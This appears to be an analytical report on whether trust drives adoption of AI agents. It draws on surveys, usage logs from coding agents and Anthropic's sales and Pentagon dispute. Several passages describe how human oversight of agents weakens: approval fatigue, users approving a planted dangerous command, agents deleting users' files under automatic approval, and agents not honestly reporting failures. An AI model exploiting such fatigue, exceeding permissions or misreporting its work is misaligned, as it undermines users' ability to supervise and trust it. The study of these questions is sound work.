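This is reasonable, because developers can check much of what an AI tool produces by reading the code and running it. In the earlier example of the building firm, checking made an agent worth using even if it got only two invoices in three right. Developers' caution shows in what they use AI for. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that is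 already serving customers. People can therefore adopt an agent without trusting it much when its work is easy to check, and trust may matter more for how much they hand over to it than for whether they use it at all.

### Does use breed trust?

People who adopt agents for other reasons may come to trust them through experience. Several surveys fit this account. In 2026, 71% of developers who used AI every day viewed it favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Capgemini, an IT services company, surveyed 1,500 executives at large companies that had begun to explore agents. According to ActuIA's *Trust, Key to Human–AI Collaboration in the Age of Agentic AI*, trust was ten percentage points above average at companies that had already deployed agents. But these comparisons have the same problem as before, because people who already trusted AI are probably more likely to use it every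 day.

Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, came closer to a test with a survey of over 1,000 people, described in its *Announcing ‘The 2026 AI Sentiment Report’* (2026). At first, 49% reported positive experiences with AI. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video of an agent solving a real customer's problem, then answered the same questions again, and the positive share rose to 74%. Because everyone watched the video, there was no comparison group, and people may have guessed which answer Intercom wanted. The video also showed a success, whereas someone whose own first encounter with an agent ends in a wrong refund might well become less positive.

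Using AI can put people off it. Developers' goodwill toward AI fell between 2024 and 2025 while more of them were using it, and 66% of respondents in 2025 complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

Trust can also grow even when things go wrong. Checksum (2026), which sells automated software testing, surveyed 105 engineering leaders. It found that 78.1% trusted AI-generated code more than they had a year earlier, while 61% had released such code and seen it cause an incident within the past 90 days. At least 39% of the leaders must therefore be in both groups. Their increased trust could be reasonable if the code had improved and they were releasing far more of it. It could also be the kind of overtrust that Lee and See warn about. The sample is small, and Checksum benefits if customers worry that they trust AI-generated code more than their testing justifies.

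If people need to trust an agent before they will try it, a good reputation helps its developer win new customers. If trust mostly comes from use, a free trial might attract more customers than a safety report, and the agent would then have to perform well to keep them. Good behaviour that users can't see would also earn the developer little trust.

### What experiments can add

An experiment could settle the direction of causation, which a survey can't. Researchers could offer the same agent to two randomly chosen groups of customers and show only one group the results of an independent audit. If the audit was favourable, that group should trust the agent more, and the researchers could record how many people in each group installed it and kept paying. This would not isolate trust perfectly, because a good audit also suggests that the agent is useful. It might be better to compare audits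 that report different behaviour when nobody checks the agent's work but the same ability to finish tasks.

Trials of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, show that companies can run experiments on this scale. Libnanews' *Developers* describes a paper that combined three of them, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot, and the combined estimate was that using it increased the number of tasks completed per week by about 26%. Some developers with access didn't use it, but the trials randomised access, not trust, so they don't show whether greater trust would have persuaded them. Researchers could use the same design to test whether use builds trust, by asking developers with and without access how much they trust Copilot at the end of the trial.

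*The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption* (2026), a guide for businesses by Wharton Human-AI Research and the company Science Says, draws on behavioural research to argue that the main barriers to adoption are now psychological. The three barriers it names are doubts about the agent's competence, a lack of trust in it, and reluctance to give it control.

The last two differ, since a manager might believe that an agent would answer her clients competently and in her interest, and still dislike it sending emails in her name before she has read them. The guide attributes 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI to concerns about control, such as being unable to audit what an agent did. It recommends agents that ask for approval and let users pause or reverse their actions.

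Some of the guide's advice doesn't depend on the agent being any good. The guide reports that a sense of ownership, which users can get from naming the agent, raises adoption by up to 20%. It also suggests describing the agent as "learning" or "improving", and giving precise figures even where round ones would be easier to read. A careless developer could do all of this as easily as a careful one. The guide also suggests pointing out full inboxes and upcoming deadlines, which would increase use because people are desperate for help, whether or not they trust the agent. But it tells developers to state clearly where their agent fails, which could bring trust closer to what the agent deserves.

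Its premise that agents already "work" is more doubtful. Developers who complain about almost-right code are describing a fault in the product rather than a psychological obstacle. The guide draws on academic studies and interviews with leaders at Google, ServiceNow, Zapier and Workato, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*. All four companies sell agents or automation and would presumably rather hear that customers are hesitant than that their products aren't good enough.

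### Who gets to choose

How much trust matters probably depends on who makes the decision.

The open-source agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in early 2026, despite public warnings about its security. Individuals ran it on their own computers and gave it orders through messaging apps, and most of them presumably did so by choice. This suggests that people don't need good grounds for trusting an agent before they adopt it.

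Trust may still have mattered. Some users may never have seen the warnings, or may have trusted OpenClaw because their friends did. Others may have understood the danger and kept the agent away from anything valuable. Enthusiasts who install a new open-source program in its first weeks also tolerate more risk than most people, and nobody knows how many more people would have installed OpenClaw without the warnings. But a useful and exciting agent can gain many users before anyone has established that it is safe, as OpenClaw did.

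An employee may use an agent because her manager expects it. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, surveyed 1,155 staff and 405 leaders in 2026. Of the developers, 41% said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt they were expected to (Gupta, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*), and 60% said their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity (IT Masters Mag, *Atlassian*). In June 2026, the DORA team warned against ranking staff by how much text they process with AI models, since such rankings raise the amount without showing that anyone has achieved more.

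High usage figures from workplaces are therefore poor evidence of trust. The usage still brings in revenue for the developer, at least until the employer questions whether the tools are worth the money. Employers can also forbid use. In 2025, 28% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use agent tools, so trusting the tools would not have made them customers at work.

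Before a large company buys an agent, its security, legal and risk staff may all have to approve it. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents at full scale, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. They may pay more attention to risk than their colleagues do, but people in such roles can stop a purchase.

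The executives Capgemini surveyed had also become more wary. The share who trusted fully autonomous agents fell from 43% to 27% in a year, and two in five thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only 2% of companies had deployed agents at scale. Low trust and low adoption go together here, but 80% of companies also lacked mature infrastructure, which would have limited deployment however much they trusted the agents. In another McKinsey survey, from May and June 2026, only 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Individual developers had adopted agents much more widely, although the surveys used different questions and covered different people.

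McKinsey and Capgemini both sell advice and services to companies adopting AI, and both conclude that trust is essential to adoption. As evidence, McKinsey reports that organisations which invest at least $25 million in responsible AI are far more likely to profit substantially from AI, and it infers that such investment does not hinder innovation. But a company can hardly spend $25 million on governing AI unless it is large and already uses a lot of it, and such companies would probably report larger profits from AI anyway.

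Still, the argument that trust must come first is more convincing for these firms than for individuals or employees. A programmer can try an agent for an afternoon and throw away its work, but a bank that connects an agent to its customers' accounts can't experiment with so little risk. Its reviewers may refuse to allow a trial without evidence of how the agent behaves. If the reviewers approve the agent, thousands of employees may then use it whether or not they trust it.

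## How does trust change what people let deployed agents do?

Once people have an agent, usage logs show how much work they hand over to it and how often they step in. Logs avoid the biggest weakness of surveys of stated trust, because they record what people did with a real agent. But they don't record why people did it, and the companies that sell the agents own most of the logs and have produced most of the studies.

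### Approvals, interruptions and unattended work

The most detailed study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) from agents that customers built on Claude. The researchers couldn't group these calls into sessions.

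At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

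The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

These figures don't necessarily show that experience changes people's behavior. The approval and interruption rates cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have delegated a lot from the start, and users the agent disappointed had probably given up long before. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would be more informative.

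### Why people can approve more and interrupt more

When people stop approving each step an agent takes, they should interrupt it more often, even if they are no more careful than before. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder that its user wants to keep. If the agent has to ask first, she clicks "no", and the log shows a rejected request. If she has turned on automatic approval, she has to stop the agent while it is working, and the log shows an interruption.

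This could in principle explain the whole increase. If users interrupted 1% of turns when they approved every action and 21% when they didn't, moving from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. But these rates are invented to match the increase, and such a wide gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users are also better at telling when they need to step in, and acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks.

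The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The four-percentage-point increase in interruptions is indeed small beside the 20-point increase in automatic approval. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

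Interrupting an agent is only one way to supervise it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, describes earlier interviews that identified four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The study also cites eye-tracking evidence that reviewers' behaviour differs from their stated intentions, which is a reason to prefer logs to interviews on this point.

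The best independent logs suggest that reviewing is much more common than interrupting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions over eight months of 2026 from open-source programmers who agreed to share them. The researchers work at Stanford, although about 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. Users interrupted in only 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but this doesn't mean they accepted whatever the agent did, because they pushed back in another 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed.

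People also pay attention to plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. They may care more about what it builds than about which commands it runs. It also takes less effort to judge one plan than a hundred commands.

People seem to supervise agents less on difficult work. In Anthropic's February study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but an early mistake can also affect more later steps.

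### How much people hand over

People are also giving agents bigger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. OpenAI employed or paid all of them. They took a random 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data, and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who sent at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

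That is a large change, but people can send a task without accepting the result. The measure also counts anyone who sent at least one big request in the month, so it would rise if people used Codex more often with requests of the same typical size.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has similar records for people who aren't mainly programmers. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers millions of users of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, from 9 July to 22 October 2025. The researchers came from Perplexity and Harvard. The average user in the group that got access first was twice as likely to try the agent as the average user in the last group, and gave it nine times as many tasks.

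This doesn't show that trust grows with experience. The first group consisted of people paying for Perplexity's $200-a-month plan and people selected from a waiting list, so they were already enthusiasts. They also had 15 weeks to use the agent, while the last group had under three. Assuming everyone started on the day they got access, the first group gave the agent less than twice as many tasks per day as the last group.

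A second Perplexity study comes closer to showing how delegation changes checking. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions in which people gave nearly identical opening requests to Perplexity's search product and to Computer, its more autonomous agent. Yang's summary, which has the same title, covers Computer's first three months. The agent worked unaided for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. Users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per request, and their follow-up requests shifted towards verifying and extending what the agent had done. So people kept checking, but they checked finished work instead of directing each step.

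Commits, which are saved changes to a project, show more directly whether people accept the code that agents write. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in a commit, and that users deleted most of the rest. The 59.4% figure doesn't show how much code lasted in the long run, since code reverted a month later still counts as accepted.

The same records show a rapid move towards full delegation. The share of sessions in which agents wrote over 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. Because these programmers chose to install a tool that publishes their sessions, they are probably keener on agents than most programmers.

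### Better behaviour, better capability, habit or fatigue?

If people delegated more because agents had become better behaved, that would support the claim that alignment work pays. None of these records shows that this happened. They measure how long agents run and what users accept, but not how well agents behave, such as whether they report their failures honestly.

There is better evidence that capability matters. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test that replays real coding sessions with simulated users, found that more capable agents needed less correction. An agent that understands its instructions also needs fewer corrections, so some of this improvement could equally count as alignment.

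But the agent itself can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic points out that its longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas if capability alone were responsible, one would expect a jump at each new release. The same argument applies to the agent's behaviour, which also changes with each release.

The Codex study points the same way. Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that such differences reflect people's circumstances, since everyone had access to similar models. OpenAI's staff had no limits on use and plenty of training. In departments such as law and recruiting, Codex's share rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, then to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort to adopt it.

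Habit may account for some of the rest. Claude Code's users had to approve each action by default. Some may have wanted to give it more freedom from the start but taken a while to change the setting. Others may have turned on automatic approval for one tedious job and never turned it off.

Many people also seem to stop checking what agents do because approval requests wear them out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that 80 involved actions approved automatically. Some users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it doesn't show what the script will do. We can't infer from these individual cases how common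 such problems are.

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Users approved 97% of the requests they did get. A careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that earlier research on permission requests also found that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat.

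The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was about to make "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, a program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Willison (2026), an independent programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

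Developers have the data to separate these explanations, or could collect it:

- To test for fatigue, a developer could randomly vary how many requests users see for equally safe actions. If people who see more requests turn on automatic approval sooner, they are probably tired of being asked.
- The change to auto mode offers a test for habit. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used it by default, while large companies' accounts still had to opt in. If most people keep whichever setting they were given, their choice says little about trust.
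- To separate behaviour from capability, a developer could give a random half of its users a version that reports its own failures more honestly but completes no more tasks. If those users came to delegate more, better behaviour would be the likely reason.
- Logs could also show what happens after a mistake. Someone whose automatic approval reflects trust should turn it off, at least for a while, when the agent deletes the wrong file. Someone who leaves it on may be acting out of habit.

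### When delegation outruns reliability

To detect overtrust, researchers have to measure both how much people delegate and how well the agent performs.

Baumann and colleagues scanned code for known kinds of security flaw before and after each commit. Code from sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything introduced about 3.8 times as many flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents wrote together. Yet users committed 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing.

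Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher acceptance rate could mean either that the agent's code suited users better or that users examined it less. The security flaws make the second explanation more likely, although code can do what the user wants and still be insecure. Some users may also have known about the risk and not cared, because they were building personal software that held no sensitive data.

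Others probably didn't know. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. They may be slow to learn otherwise, because a flaw does no visible damage until somebody exploits it. Meanwhile, other agents may build on the faulty code. Pranav V and colleagues point out that a developer who never rereads an agent's design still depends on it, because later agents fit their work to it.

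### What deeper delegation is worth to the seller

Many developers charge businesses by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so businesses pay more when they delegate more work.

The Codex figures show how large the effect on usage can be. Among users at organisations outside OpenAI, only 17.3% used Codex in a four-week period, but it produced 63.3% of the group's combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens. This implies the average Codex user got eight to ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues give no revenue figures, and people with a lot of work to hand over are presumably the first to adopt an agent.

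*SWE-chat* reports a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and $0.92 when the user and the agent shared the work. As a rough estimate, a programmer who commits 5,000 lines a month would generate about $136 in usage charges with full delegation and $46 with shared work. Moving from shared work to full delegation would therefore raise the seller's monthly revenue by about $90, and its profit by less, because the seller has to pay for computing power.

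Some of the extra money pays for waste, since customers are charged for code they throw away. A better-behaved agent might bring in less revenue per task. If it needed a third fewer tokens because it misunderstood fewer instructions, customers would have to give it 50% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. They might delegate more to an agent that wastes less of their time, but it is unclear whether they would delegate that much more.

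When customers on a flat subscription delegate more, the seller's costs rise but its revenue doesn't. The seller gains only if those customers stay longer or move to a more expensive plan, such as Perplexity's $200-a-month plan, whose subscribers were among the first to use Comet.

Approval requests also limit usage, because an agent waiting for an answer isn't doing billable work. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, although those who chose it may have been more productive anyway. A seller that charges by use therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to remove these requests.

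## Do buyers choose the developer with the safer reputation?

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it presents itself as the developer that puts safety first and competes with OpenAI for many of the same customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes safety helps it sell. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Anthropic's sales have since grown extraordinarily fast, but its reputation is only one of several possible reasons.

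### Anthropic's revenue

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the filing listed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

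An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter results. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. Over the summer, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

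Much of this growth came from customers Anthropic already had. The filing reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900 as a group, including those who left or cut back. Total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times the total for the same period a year earlier. If the two figures cover similar customers and periods, existing customers account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. A safe reputation could have helped win these customers, but by 2026 they could judge Claude from their own experience.

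Anthropic cautiously suggests in the filing that its "safety-focused positioning" draws enterprises to it. The company can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so it had reason to be more careful than in an advertisement. It also knows what customers tell its sales staff. But it was trying to sell shares, and it benefits if investors think safety brings in business. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue. Both statements can be true, and we can't tell from either how many customers would have gone elsewhere if Anthropic had seemed less safe.

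### Anthropic's share of business customers

Revenue figures can't show whether buyers preferred Anthropic to its rivals, because the whole market was growing. The best public evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. Each month it calculates what share of them paid each AI developer. The table combines figures from several of its reports, from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist.

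| Month of payment | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026, new method | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) made headlines in May by reporting that Anthropic had taken the lead in April. In June, Ramp changed its method to capture more of what large companies spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that, under the new method, Anthropic rose by 2.5 percentage points to 41% in May and OpenAI slipped by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Working back from these changes gives the second set of April figures in the table, in which OpenAI was still slightly ahead. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring of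 2026 by either method, but the lead is so small that the month depends on the method.

The two developers' shares also overlap. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses paid for some kind of AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Many buyers could add Claude to ChatGPT without deciding which developer they trusted more. Anthropic's share rose by 30 points in a year (partly because of the new method) without OpenAI's falling.

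Ramp's data are also limited. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp's customers are mostly American, and that the index records who pays but not how much they use or spend. A firm that buys one subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions, although Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

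Ramp's index also misses AI that comes free with other products. Google includes its Gemini models in office software that many companies already have, so the index probably understates Gemini's use by a wide margin. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies through Air Street Capital, stresses that a payment doesn't show how widely a company uses AI or whether it gained anything from it.

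Other Ramp figures are less favourable to Anthropic. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports that as of March 2026, 56% of organisations that bought generative AI used Anthropic and 84% used OpenAI. These percentages exclude businesses that buy no AI, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### Other reasons to buy from Anthropic

Anthropic's success with coding agents is probably the most important rival explanation for its rise. Kharazian attributes the rise partly to that success, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. A company with a very good coding agent would have won a large share of this market even if buyers had not cared about safety.

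Following a programmer's intent is part of a coding agent's job, so doing the job well depends partly on alignment. But the programmer would value the agent for its work, and might never learn whether its developer had a reputation for safety.

The slower third quarter fits this explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes it mostly to the relative quality of Anthropic's models, saying that users disliked several of them and that OpenAI had released an impressive one. He also mentions data retention for Anthropic's Fable model and claims that demand is weaker in summer. If he is right, sales respond to the latest model faster than reputations usually change. Falling prices may have contributed too. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, so customers could use more AI while their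 bills grew slowly.

Kharazian's own explanation, in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, starts with engineers and AI enthusiasts, who liked Claude early on and then brought it to everyone else. The March data support this. Among venture-funded companies, 66% paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. Anthropic also led in information (63% to 54%), finance (52% to 46%) and professional services (47% to 44%), while OpenAI led in every other sector.

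If buyers chose Anthropic mainly for its safety, one might have expected it to lead first in fields where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as medicine. Its lead in finance could reflect caution, since banks face strict rules, or the number of young financial technology companies that use Ramp. Anthropic describes a similar path from enthusiasts to everyone else in its S-1, where it calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports, because people who like Claude ask for it at work.

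In the spring, Kharazian judged OpenAI's Codex to be cheaper than Claude Code, roughly as good overall and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. Companies usually buy the cheaper of two similar products, so something other than price and benchmark scores seems to have attracted these buyers.

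A reputation for safety might explain Anthropic's higher price, which would then be the kind of premium that Shapiro's model predicts. But buyers would also pay extra for an agent that worked better on their own code than its benchmark scores suggested. Kharazian wondered whether Anthropic had simply become "cool", and compared the choice of an AI model to the coloured message bubbles that distinguish iPhone owners from others. By May, after outages and complaints about quality, he was warning that customers could switch to Codex at almost no cost.

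Anthropic's sales also depended on how much computing power it could get. In the spring it couldn't serve all its customers, and even paying users ran into limits, so its share may have understated how much people wanted Claude. Part of the second-quarter jump in revenue could also reflect new computing capacity rather than a change in buyers' preferences. One of its suppliers is SpaceXAI, a competitor from which it has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing services.

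Kharazian inferred these reasons from payments and did not ask the buyers. Surveys of buyers can help, but the people who run them may have a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that surveys companies about the models they use, owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks like the natural choice for business.

Even an independent survey would need careful wording. A manager who says she chose a model for its "safety and security" may mean that it won't leak her customers' records, that its developer will accept liability, or that it won't delete her files. Few buyers are likely to mean that the model behaves well when unobserved. McKinsey's finding that security and risk concerns hold companies back doesn't show how those companies choose between developers. Researchers could learn more by showing buyers pairs of offers that differ in price, coding ability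 and the results of an independent safety audit, and measuring how much extra they would pay for the better audit result.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic's reputation changed suddenly while its product stayed the same. This is close to a natural experiment, in which events change one possible cause and leave the others mostly unchanged.

The US Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract or to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that affects firms doing business with the Pentagon. On 27 February, he announced the designation, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The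 next day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Consumers reacted at once. Digiday collected estimates from several companies that track apps:

- On 1 March, Americans downloaded Claude 185,510 times, 69% more than the day before. They downloaded ChatGPT 312,210 times, an increase of just under 4%.
- Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT.
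- Uninstalls of ChatGPT in the US rose by 295%.

The last figure is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. A 295% increase means that almost four times as many people removed the app as before, but a percentage alone doesn't show how many people that was. ChatGPT had about 900 million users worldwide and was still getting more new downloads in the US than Claude. Someone who removes the app can also keep using the website or reinstall the app later.

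Claude was already rising in Apple's chart before the dispute peaked, from number 131 on 30 January to the top 20 for most of February. Something else must therefore explain much of its climb, but the final jump came so soon after the news that the dispute almost certainly caused most of it.

#### How long did the effect last?

Digiday's figures end in early March, so they can't show how many of the new users stayed. In June, an analyst at the research company Emarketer said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. This suggests the surge did not make Claude a serious rival to ChatGPT among consumers, but Claude could have kept most of its new users and still been far behind.

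Ramp's data cover a longer period. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, 4.9 in February, 6.3 in March and 3.8 in April. Almost all of February's gain came before the designation. March's gain was 1.4 points larger than February's, but February's was already about two points larger than January's, so the increase in March was no more than the existing trend would have produced. By August, under Ramp's new method, the monthly gain had fallen to about a third of a point.

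If the dispute increased business adoption, the effect was too small to distinguish from growth already under way. The dispute might also have attracted some companies that admired the refusal while deterring others from using a supplier that the government had called a risk. Kharazian concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the designation. They may have expected it not to last, since a judge temporarily blocked it within weeks.

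#### What did the refusal cost?

The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other business. Even if the whole $200 million had been due in one year, it would have been about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue and well under 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Digiday suggested that the $200 million might turn out to be the best marketing money Silicon Valley had spent in years.

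That comparison slightly understates Anthropic's financial risk, because the company stood to lose more than the contract. Six months' notice from every federal agency also puts future government sales at risk, and if the designation had stood, Anthropic might have lost customers among the many companies that supply the military. Its managers couldn't have known in February that a judge would intervene. The size of the risk also made the refusal better evidence than an advertisement that Anthropic cared about its restrictions, since a company that didn't care could have avoided the risk by dropping them.

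#### Alignment or politics?

In the week before 1 March, people learned more about the company, in particular whom it was willing to defy. Claude's behavior did not improve that week, so the new users can't have been responding to an improvement in alignment.

They may still have been responding to evidence of trustworthiness. A company that sticks to its rules under pressure from a president shows what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, and may also keep its promises to customers. Someone worried about what an AI developer will do with her private conversations could reasonably care whether it refuses to help with mass surveillance.

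Other people probably downloaded Claude to take sides in the political dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. A Democratic senator and the singer Katy Perry were among those who publicly took up Claude. Some of the new users must also have downloaded it because it was in the news so much.

Data on public opinion suggest that anger at OpenAI mattered more than admiration for Anthropic. Pulsar, a company that analyses online conversation, scored how positively people talked about each developer from 0 to 100. After the dispute, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounted for about 70% of the increase in the gap between them. If users mainly wanted to punish OpenAI, a developer with no particular reputation for safety might also have gained from the boycott, as long as it had stayed out of the dispute.

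In the same week, Anthropic also weakened one of its best-known safety commitments by dropping its pledge to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee that they were safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if the others kept going. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

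Anthropic had its best weekend ever on the app charts, though the two pieces of news should have had opposite effects on customers who followed its safety policy closely. The pledge had more to do with alignment and safety work than the dispute over military contracts did, because it concerned whether Anthropic would train dangerous models at all. Most new users had probably never heard of it. Some may have known about it and agreed with Kaplan, or thought the refusal mattered more, so the downloads don't prove indifference to the pledge. But Digiday seems right that the public responded to "the fight it can see".

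This is discouraging for a developer deciding how to spend its safety budget. A public stand that reporters could describe in one sentence brought in many thousands of users within days. But dropping a technical commitment had no visible effect on sales, so keeping it might not have earned the developer anything.

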